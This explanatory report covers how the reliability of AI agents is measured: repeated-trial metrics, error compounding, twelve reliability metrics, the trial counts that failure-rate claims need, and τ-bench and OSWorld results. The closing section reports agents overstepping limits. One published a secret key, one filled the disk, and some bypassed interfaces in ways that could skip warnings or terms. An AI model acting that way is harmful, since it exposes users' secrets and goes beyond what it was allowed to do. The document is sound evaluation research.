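The gap between the two measures can be large. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks in simulated business software. Depending on the model, 85% to 92% of tasks were completed at least once (pass@5), but only 42% to 86% were completed on all five attempts (pass^5). The models therefore differed mainly in how often they could repeat a success.

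Training can also improve one measure of reliability while barely changing another. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its average success rate on booking tasks rose from 53% to 63%, but across all five types of business, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already sometimes do.

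### Two agents that both average 80%

A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its individual tasks. Calculating pass^k from the average success rate instead can give the wrong answer, as these two invented agents show:

| Measure | Agent A solves every task with probability 0.8 | Agent B always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass@3 | 0.992 | 0.8 |
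| pass^3 | 0.512 | 0.8 |

Agent B is usually easier to deploy. Its developer can find out which bookings fail, such as trips with an infant or flights on two airlines, and either fix the fault or pass those requests to a person. The remaining bookings are safe to automate. Agent A can fail on any booking, so somebody has to check all of them. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as the difference between accuracy, which depends on how often an agent fails, and reliability, which depends on how it fails.

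This advantage depends on recognising the difficult bookings before the agent acts. Otherwise, Agent B fails every time it books for a traveller with an infant, whereas Agent A might succeed on a second attempt, if trying again is safe.

pass^3 also describes three attempts at the same task, not three different tasks. If a user makes three different bookings, chosen at random from a large set, the chance that all three succeed is 0.512 with either agent. Someone who books a different trip each month therefore gains nothing from Agent B's consistency until its developer has dealt with the bookings it can't make.

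### Multiplying the success rates of steps

A common argument estimates an agent's reliability on long tasks from its success rate on a single step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and booking a trip takes 70 steps, the chance of getting every step right is 0.99^70, or about 0.49, so the agent would fail more than half of tasks of this length.

This calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another, and that a single error ruins the whole task. All three assumptions can be false for agents that book travel.

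If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but detects and corrects half of those errors in time, only 0.5% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of completing a 70-step task then rises from 0.99^70, or about 0.49, to 0.995^70, or about 0.70. A search with the wrong dates is easy to redo, but a non-refundable payment is much harder to reverse.

Errors can also share a cause, as when one misread date makes the search, the choice and the payment all wrong, so the per-step error rate alone doesn't determine the overall success rate. With a 1% chance of error at each of 70 steps, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 30%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors occur in the same 1% of runs.

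Some steps are much riskier than others. Suppose a booking takes 70 steps, and 69 of them never fail but the payment step fails 70% of the time. The average success rate per step is 99%, but only 30% of bookings succeed. A developer who looked only at the average could miss the problem with the payment step.

Wan and colleagues tested the calculation by combining short tasks into chains of up to 20 dependent ones. For chains of two, the predicted and actual success rates were almost identical, at about 84%. For chains of 20, multiplying the separate success rates predicted 41.4%, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time. (These figures leave out groups of chains containing many that no model could complete.)

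Part of this gap comes from the grading. An agent could pass a chain without completing every intermediate task, as long as the final result and certain earlier ones were correct. In successful runs on the 20-task chains, agents made a median of only 14 tool calls. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that handles the early tasks in a simulated business tends to handle the later ones too. Long chains were still harder than single tasks, on which the models succeeded 93% of the time.

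In 77% of the failed runs on these long chains, the agent left the software in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of those runs came from two of the nine simulated businesses.

Agents don't always recover from errors, even when they have the information they need. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The sample included only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice an error and go on to succeed.

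*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, for reasons that researchers can't yet reliably predict. To learn how an agent handles 70-step trips, a developer therefore has to test it on complete trips.

### Twelve metrics for four kinds of reliability

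Success rates, even over repeated attempts, don't measure how well an agent handles unusual conditions, whether it detects its own failures, or how much damage it does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes twelve metrics to cover these. The metrics fall into four categories that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

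Every metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The booking examples in the table are invented.

| Metric | What it measures | Booking example |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistency** | | |
| Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | The same hotel request succeeds three times and fails twice |
| Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions | One run checks the cancellation terms and another skips them |
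| Order of actions | Whether runs take their actions in the same order | One run checks the terms before paying, another afterwards |
| Resources | Whether runs need similar amounts of time, money and computing | The same booking takes two minutes one day and forty the next |
| **Robustness** | | |
| Faults | How well the agent does when tools fail | A hotel search times out, and the agent repeats it instead of reporting that there are no rooms |
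| Environment | How well it does when data or tools change form but not meaning | The hotel's system changes its date format, and the agent still books the right night |
| Prompt | How well it does when the user words the request differently | "Friday morning" and "Friday AM" lead to the same flight |
| **Predictability** | | |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | About nine in ten of the bookings it rates as 90% certain are correct |
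| Discrimination | Whether successes receive higher confidence than failures | It is less confident about a booking at the wrong airport than about correct ones |
| Brier score | How far stated confidence is from each actual outcome | A wrong booking lowers the score more at 95% confidence than at 55% |
| **Safety** | | |
| Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of the set rules | It never changes a reservation without the user's agreement |
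| Harm severity | How serious the violations are when they occur | An unwanted $5 seat fee counts for less than cancelling the wrong trip |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Agent A, with a true success rate of 0.8 on every task, would score 0.36, and Agent B would score 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, because the metric is designed to measure only whether results are consistent, not whether they are good. With the five runs per task that Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 on average, instead of the 0 that the formula gives for its true success rate.

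Each robustness metric is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If an agent completes 80% of bookings normally and 72% when the requests are reworded, its prompt robustness is 0.9. An agent that completes only 10% under both conditions scores 1, so the score means little without the underlying success rate.

The measure of predictability uses the agent's rating of its own confidence, which it gives after finishing the task. For a booking, the rating comes after payment, so a low one is too late to stop the purchase, but it can prompt the user to check the reservation while cancellation is still free.

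The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the most severe consequences, still scores 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score, which averages the other three headings, and treat any decline in the safety score as a separate warning. None of the twelve metrics covers deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

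Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure, what range of tasks an agent will face or what its normal conditions are. They offer their metrics as a practical substitute in the meantime. When they applied the metrics to 15 models, they found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years.

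### Objections to the framework

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do. They accept that a perfect agent would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but note that current agents are far from perfect.

They also say they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise the reliability score. The formulas achieve this only in part. If Agent A's success rate rose from 80% to 95% on every task, its outcome consistency would rise from 0.36 to 0.81. The overall total measures predictability only by a Brier-based score, which equals the success rate for an agent that always claims to be certain. Part of any improvement in reliability may therefore come from higher accuracy.

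Consistency isn't always desirable. A tool for generating holiday ideas shouldn't suggest Lisbon every time, and a booking agent that tries a second website when the first fails may be more useful than one that always follows the same steps. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of the framework can leave out or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose.

A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research, praised the framework but wanted more guidance on choosing those weights. A bank, for instance, would care more about harmful errors than about varying costs. The reviewer also suspected that some metrics might be correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same quality twice. The reviewer's other concerns were that agents rate their own confidence, that a language model judges how harmful their errors are, and that the results come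 from only two benchmarks.

The published version acknowledges the last two problems and states that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. It still uses equal weights by default, offers no procedure for choosing other weights, and leaves the relationships between the four headings to future research.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft proposal for banks, avoids the problem of weights by having no overall score. It recommends similar metrics but recommends reporting each one separately, with minimum results that the bank sets before testing. An agent that fails a safety minimum doesn't qualify, however well it does on average. A travel company could likewise set a maximum rate of unauthorised payments and reject any agent that exceeded it, even if the agent was fast and consistent.

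### How many trials a strong claim needs

A small test provides little information about rare failures, even with a well-chosen metric. Suppose an agent makes eight correct bookings in eight attempts. Its estimated pass^3 is 1, but an agent that fails 31% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result. At the 95% confidence level, the test therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 31%.

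The general formula for *n* independent trials without a failure is:

**highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the agent's failure rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 100 errors in 10,000 bookings. This is because an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99^300 chance, or about 4.9%, of completing 300 trials without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the number of failure-free trials needed for a limit of 1%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, calculates higher limits for fewer trials, 13.9% after 20 without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

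| Claim at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 |
| Fails less than 0.01% of the time | 29,956 |
| Fails less than 0.001% of the time | 299,572 |

Rabanser and colleagues set a target of 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for high-stakes work without supervision. Demonstrating this would take about 3,000 to 300,000 trials without a single failure. One failure raises the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate below 1% from 299 to 473.

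Small tests are also weak for comparing two low failure rates. Kaur considers a test of 520 trials, which an agent with a 0.1% failure rate has a 59% chance of completing without a failure. An agent with half that failure rate has a 77% chance. A test with no failures is therefore only weak evidence that a developer has halved the failure rate.

These calculations also require the trials to be independent and to resemble real use. Running 30 bookings ten times each gives 300 runs, but it reveals little about a kind of trip that isn't among the 30. Milletarì and Kundu divide the uncertainty in an average score into two parts:

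**variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks**

Repeating the same tasks reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the error from testing only a sample of possible tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 different tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, making the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

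Hsu and colleagues tie each reliability claim to one combination of model, harness, tools and permissions, so earlier trials may no longer support the claim after the model or a tool changes. To keep claiming a failure rate below 0.1%, a developer might then need another 2,995 trials without a failure.

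## How reliable are agents in simulated airline and shop service?

In τ-bench and its successors, which test agents with simulated customers, the best agents complete about four in five airline tasks on a single attempt. They complete nearly all tasks in technical support for phones, but fewer than two in five in banking, where they first have to find the relevant rules.

### How τ-bench works

Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024. In each task, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database of reservations or orders. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the state that correct handling would have produced, and the agent gets no credit if the two differ.

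In one airline task, a customer named Mia Li has a ticket to Los Angeles but wants to fly to San Francisco instead, on the same day.

1. The simulated customer has private instructions: ask for the change, and if the airline doesn't allow it, ask the agent to cancel the ticket and book a new one. It should also be concise. The agent sees only what the customer types.
2. The agent's policy gives the time as 15:00 on 15 May 2024. Nobody may modify a basic economy ticket, or cancel one more than 24 hours after booking it.
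3. The agent looks up the reservation (a read action). It is a basic economy ticket, booked at 18:00 on 14 May. The policy therefore rules out a change, but only 21 hours have passed, so Mia can still cancel.
4. The agent should explain this, then cancel the old ticket and book the new flight. Both are write actions.
5. The agent passes if the database shows the old reservation as cancelled and the right new one in its place. It fails if it changes the original ticket against the rules, or wrongly tells Mia that nothing can be done.

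The task requires no unusual knowledge. The agent has to identify the fare type, subtract one time from another and treat a ban on changes as separate from a ban on cancelling.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Agents found such tasks hard in 2024. Sierra's *tau-bench*, the page that accompanies the benchmark's code, lists these results for models that have long since been replaced:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 |
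|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tasks: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 69.2% | 57.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% |
| Shop tasks: GPT-4o | 60.4% | 49.1% | 43.0% | 38.3% |
| Airline tasks: GPT-4o, acting directly | 36.5% | 21.7% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
| Airline tasks: GPT-4o, writing out its reasoning before each action | 32.5% | 23.3% | 18.5% | 16.0% |

Over eight attempts, the share of tasks that agents of this generation solved every time fell to about 25%.

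If every shop task had been equally hard for GPT-4o, its pass^4, the chance of passing a task on all four attempts, would have been 0.604^4, or 13%. The actual figure of 38% means that GPT-4o passed some tasks almost every time and others rarely. On the airline tasks, writing out the reasoning lowered the success rate on a single attempt but raised pass^4. The increase was only two percentage points, or one task out of 50, so it may be due to chance.

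By 2025, the best models passed more than 80% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and researchers had begun to add difficulties missing from the original test. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for a telecoms company, where the customer has tools too. If someone's phone has lost its connection, for example, the agent may have to talk them through changing a setting that only they can reach, and rely on them to do it and report the result. Agents' pass@1 fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a user instead of doing everything themselves, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later benchmark for voice agents.

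The scores no longer show much of that difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 99.3% of the telecoms tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 98.9%, according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. With scores this high, the test is of little use for comparing leading models.

Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, corrected many of the older tasks and added voice calls and a simulated bank. The bank's rules are spread over 698 documents, and some of the tools an agent needs appear only there. To handle a disputed payment, the agent may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. Finding the rules was only part of the problem, because the model still succeeded on only 40% when Sierra gave it exactly the documents it needed.

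In the voice test, the simulated customer may have an accent, call from a noisy café on a poor line, and interrupt. Text agents passed about 85% of tasks with models that reason before answering and about 54% with models that don't. Voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI passed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. They often failed at the start of the call, when they misheard a name or one letter of a confirmation code and could not verify who was calling.

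Banking scores have risen since. Sierra reported a best score of about 37% in a later update that covers Claude Opus 4.7. In October 2026, Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, scored 38.1% in banking, 69.9% on shop tasks, 76.7% on airline tasks and 94.7% in telecoms (LLM Reference's *tau-bench*). Opus 4.6 had already scored higher in telecoms, so leading models may well exceed Kolibri-1's airline and shop scores too.

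These newer figures are all from single attempts, so they don't show how often an agent could repeat a success. Sierra did find in its banking tests that some lower-scoring models were much more consistent over repeated trials than higher-scoring ones.

### What faulty answer keys did to the scores

The telecoms tasks may look easier than the shop and airline tasks partly because they contain fewer mistakes. Barres and Dong generated them automatically from small components with outcomes that software can check for correctness. People wrote the older answer keys, and 24 of the original 50 airline tasks have known faults. Besides the wrong passengers and misapplied compensation rules described earlier, some keys require the agent to make cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks ask for flights on dates that have already passed.

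Princeton University researchers publish results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks and, in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, on the 26 tasks without known faults. Averaging over the agents gives:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, best agent | 58.8% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy, average | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Consistency, average | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Predictability, average | 0.53 | 0.67 |
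| Robustness, average | 0.95 | 0.94 |

These averages imply that the agents passed only about 25% of the faulty tasks. An agent that passed every clean task and failed every faulty one would have scored 52% on the original test. A reader who trusted that score would have wrongly concluded that the agent mishandled about half its customers.

The faults also made agents look overconfident. An agent that rebooks a flight correctly and is sure of it loses points on predictability if the answer key is wrong. Consistency scores hardly changed, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times fails a faulty task all five times.

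Some of the increase in accuracy may instead have occurred because the 26 remaining tasks are easier than the 24 that the researchers removed. Complicated tasks give the person writing the answer key more chances to make a mistake.

Other faults can raise scores. In December 2025, the same group withdrew the results of one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard. Some of the worked examples in the agent's instructions came from the test.

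### The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 clean tasks to test whether newer models are also more reliable. They added 165 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and reading files. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted every task five times. The researchers also ran the tasks with requests reworded to resemble hurried typing, with a 20% chance of a fault in each tool call, and with changed data formats.

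The mid-2026 version of the study includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released that April or May. It concludes that two years of large accuracy gains produced only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. τ-bench is more relevant to bookings because GAIA tasks end in a short factual answer instead of a write action.

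Outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, provides the clearest support for the claim. The table shows five of the 13 agents in *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, whose results table doesn't name the models. The last column follows from the consistency score, assuming five runs per task.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that two attempts at the same task end differently |
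|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 14% |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 22% |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 31% |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 43% |
| 59.2% | 0.65 | 22% |

The agent with 78.5% accuracy is much better at the job than the one with 59.2%, but its result on one attempt is a weaker guide to its result on the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so they vary more from run to run. The least accurate of the 13, at 32.1%, scored 0.69 for consistency, mostly because it failed many tasks every time.

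Other kinds of reliability did improve. Newer models broke fewer rules, although charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But on the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no useful guide to which bookings were wrong, so it would have been little help to a developer who wanted to send only the doubtful ones to a person. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance when the researchers used confidence to decide which results to trust.

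### How well the claim holds up

The gains in the overall reliability score are small partly because of how the researchers calculate it. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most agents have little room to improve there. In *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, seven of the 13 agents have perfect scores for handling tool faults, and nine do for handling changed formats. Even the agent with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.91 for robustness overall.

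Another two-ninths of the score depends on whether an agent repeats the same actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. All 13 agents score similarly on these measures, and passengers have little reason to care about some of what they capture, such as whether the agent checks the fare before or after the passenger list. Outcome consistency matters more to passengers but counts for only one-ninth of the score.

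As a result, the overall reliability scores range only from 0.68 to 0.88, which makes reliability look slow to improve compared with accuracy. It lags only slightly when both are measured by how far agents are from perfect. The agent with the lowest reliability score fails 57.7% of tasks and the one with the highest fails 16.9%, a reduction of about 70%. Between the same two agents, the distance from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.32 to 0.12, a reduction of a little over 60%.

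Accuracy and the overall reliability score also rise together across the 13 agents, with a correlation of 0.92. Most of this comes from predictability, whose correlation with accuracy is 0.96. The correlation for outcome consistency is only 0.25, which could easily be chance with so few agents. These figures compare agents with one another and don't directly measure change over time, but they suggest that the claim is stronger for consistency than for reliability as a whole.

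The scores also come from only 26 tasks. The standard error of an outcome consistency score can therefore be as high as 0.09, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.50 in the table might disappear with different tasks. The two most accurate agents differ by three successful runs out of 130. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one harness on each benchmark and set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in a product.

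More capable models have come out since May 2026, and the study can't show whether they have closed the gap. Some evidence suggests they haven't. In CoworkerBench, the office test released in November, even GPT-6.2 Astra passed far fewer tasks on all three attempts than on a single one. Those tasks are very different from changing a flight, so the result shows that agents are still inconsistent, but not whether they are becoming less so.

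Newer agents still fail less often than older ones. A traveller whose agent succeeds 83% of the time will have far fewer wrong bookings than one whose agent succeeds 42% of the time, regardless of which requests fail. But developers can't assume that a more accurate model will fail on the same requests as the model it replaces.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

Gupta's ReliabilityBench, the test described earlier in which tools are made to fail, varied the number of attempts, the wording of the request and the rate of tool failures, both separately and together. It ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced, in two types of agent each, for a total of 1,280 runs on tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The benchmark counted a reworded request as understood if it led to the same final state as the original.

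Agents succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and in 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests without changing their meaning, so the failure rate nearly quadrupled, from 3.1% to 11.9%. Dividing the second success rate by the first gives a prompt robustness of 0.91. In the Princeton results, prompt robustness ranges from 0.74 to 1.00, and in most cases it varies more between agents than their handling of tool faults does.

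Rate limits were the most damaging of the tool failures. A service with a rate limit temporarily refuses requests when it has received too many. An agent that retries immediately can make the problem worse.

Gupta's agents started from a much higher success rate than GPT-4o had on τ-bench, which suggests their tasks were easier. Unusual phrasing might therefore cause more trouble on harder tasks. The Princeton results point in that direction. Rewording did little harm to most leading models on the airline tasks, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but it caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA's open-ended questions.

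### What simulated customers cannot show

A simulated customer can refer to its instructions throughout the conversation. A real traveller may give the wrong date, forget which of two bookings needs changing, or agree to something without reading it. Test designers can build in some of this behaviour, but only what they think to include. For example, τ³-bench has settings for how patient a caller is and how often they interrupt.

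The simulation can also make agents look worse than they are. If the model playing the customer misstates a detail or leaves too early, the agent may fail even if it made no mistake. Barres and Dong tried to reduce this problem by letting their simulated customers see and do only what the simulated phone allowed.

Scores also depend on the model that plays the customer. Steel's leaderboard of published results lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 70.2% overall and GPT-5.2 at 69.9%. The two results come from different test set-ups, so the 0.3-point difference doesn't show which model performs better.

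*DuplexWorld* criticizes recent voice benchmarks because the rest of the simulated world doesn't change while the customer and agent talk, so "nothing happens between utterances". In a real booking, someone else can take the last room or the fare can rise while the user is still deciding.

Grading by the final database also misses mistakes that don't affect it. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already knew the reference number. The caller is the right person, so the final database is correct and the agent passes. But the agent could also skip the check for an impostor who guessed a reference number. To find such violations, the researchers had a language model read the full conversations.

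The agent in τ-bench also works for the airline. Its instructions contain the airline's rules, and its tools connect directly to the airline's records. An agent that works for the traveller may have to find the cancellation terms on a web page, and often can't check the supplier's database to see whether its request succeeded. The banking tasks are more like this in one way, because the agent has to search for the rules, and the best published scores on those tasks are still below 40%.

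## How reliable are agents on real computers, websites and everyday apps?

Agents that work through a screen can complete most short desktop tasks at least once, but far fewer of them every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated runs on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. One agent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and all ten times on about 36% (pass^10). On roughly 42% of tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

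The overall score barely shows this, because the number of failures stays nearly the same from run to run even as the set of failed tasks changes. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, the same combination averaged 62.6% over ten complete runs, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points.

### Why an agent fails a task it has already solved

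Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three possible causes: randomness, ambiguous requests and changes of plan. They altered one condition at a time and ran each task three times.

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different actions. The researchers removed this randomness from three smaller models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. When Qwen3-VL was also made to reuse one plan, its score recovered to 21.9%. Even without random choices, OpenCUA succeeded on 25.9% of single attempts but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs, so something else must also have differed between runs.

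Small differences on the screen may partly explain this. When the researchers made cosmetic changes that didn't affect the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved significantly fewer tasks every time. GPT-5 also did worse, but that drop could be due to chance.

The table gives pass^3 for the three larger models in the study.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
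| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer request | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries, told only that the attempt failed | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clearer request and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

An agent can fail a test because the request has several reasonable readings and the test accepts only one. If a user asks for a hotel "for the weekend", an agent might book from Friday on one run and from Saturday on the next. Rewriting the requests to spell out what counted as success raised GPT-5's pass^3 by 12 percentage points, Claude's by 6 and Kimi's by less than 3. Explaining a failed attempt and letting the agent try again helped all three models more than rewriting the requests did.

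The researchers used the benchmark's grading software both to rewrite the requests and to detect failures. A traveller can also clarify what they meant, but may not notice that the agent has misunderstood until after it has paid, when another attempt could buy a second room. The results therefore support having the agent ask a question before booking more than having it retry afterwards.

**Changing plans.** An agent may also choose a different method each time, and some methods are more dependable than others. Starting from the clearer requests, the researchers had a system review earlier runs and gave the agent a plan based on what had worked and failed. After one revision of the plan, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen by a further 7.5 points and Kimi's by about 4. Claude did worse with the first plan, then recovered most of the loss. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because Claude often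 works by writing code, and the review captured the code's effects poorly. They also gave the reviewing system a record of which runs had succeeded, which a commercial product would often lack.

Ambiguity and planning affected GPT-5 more than cosmetic changes did, but no remedy worked equally well for every model. Even with the most helpful feedback, each model failed at least one of three runs on about 30–37% of tasks. These figures are from early 2026, and newer versions of all three models are now available.

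### The best score and the human baseline

According to gentic.news, people complete 72.4% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model to beat the human score, with 75% (Future Humanism, 2026). By 7 August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can write code as well as click, had the highest score for a complete system, at 90.2%.

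Both of these scores come from a single run, so the standard deviation of 0.0 listed beside them in Yutori's table doesn't measure variation between runs. An agent that averages 86% over three attempts at each task could solve anywhere from 58% to 86% of tasks all three times, depending on whether its failures are spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few. With ten attempts, the range is 0% to 86%.

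Some entries on the leaderboard also benefit from attempting each task several times and keeping one result, which an agent can do when editing a document but not when paying for a hotel. Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 69.9% when it made ten attempts at each task and kept the one that a judging model preferred, compared with 62.6% for one attempt.

Grading errors, by contrast, make agents look worse than they are. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) used two language models and two groups of people to review 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. Of these, 23 (15.3%) were not real failures: the agent had met the request in 16, and the task was broken in the other seven. On OSWorld, 10 of 57 failures were wrongly recorded. In one broken task, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

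If the same share of Claude Fable 5's failures were wrongly recorded, its score would rise from 86% to about 88.5%. The share could now be higher, since better agents solve more of the fair tasks, so broken tasks make up more of their remaining failures. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their review doesn't show how many successes were also wrongly recorded. A checker that accepts only one of several valid methods can also make a dependable agent look erratic, because the agent passes only when it happens to choose that method.

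### A mock hotel booking

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median of about 1.6 hours. They include reimbursement claims, visa forms and video editing. The agents use desktop software and 31 websites that the researchers host, including an email service, a bank and a travel site called TravelHub.

In one task, the agent must open TravelHub's page for the hotel Le Meurice, select the Deluxe Suite, and stop before the user enters personal information (Steel's *OSWorld 2.0*). The task involves no real booking and leaves out both of a booking's write actions, which are entering the traveller's details and paying.

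Agents can fail at tasks people do without much thought, such as closing a promotional pop-up that keeps moving across the page. The agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved.

Researchers test agents on copies of websites because live sites change and often block automated visitors. In their audit, Dong and colleagues found that 5 of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench, a test that uses the open web, were due to broken tasks. In one task, one search engine returned an error and another demanded a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. Copied sites make the test fairer, but an agent booking travel will meet those obstacles on real sites, so its success rate there may be lower.

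Scores on older browser tests vary widely. According to Steel, the top scores in July 2026 were 98.5% on WebVoyager and 74.3% on WebArena. WebArena's grading is doubtful, though. Dong and colleagues judged that 5 of the 23 attempts it marked as failures in their sample had met the request.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports a strict score, which is the share of tasks the agent completes in full, and a partial score, which gives credit for each check the agent passes out of about 27 per task. A booking with the right hotel, guests and price but the wrong month could earn most of the partial credit, so the strict score matters more to a traveller.

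| Agent | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |

The last two rows come from Steel. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the others. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only partial scores, on a subset of tasks that work offline: 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5.

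The models tested in June did much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. They mostly managed the individual clicks and commands, but failed by dropping a condition, missing a message that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, or not checking the result. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

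The researchers also checked a subset of tasks for harmful side effects. One agent published a software project with a secret access key still in it. Another had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for instance by pulling data directly from a web page's internal state. That isn't always harmful, but on a booking site the agent could skip a warning or terms that the page would have shown.

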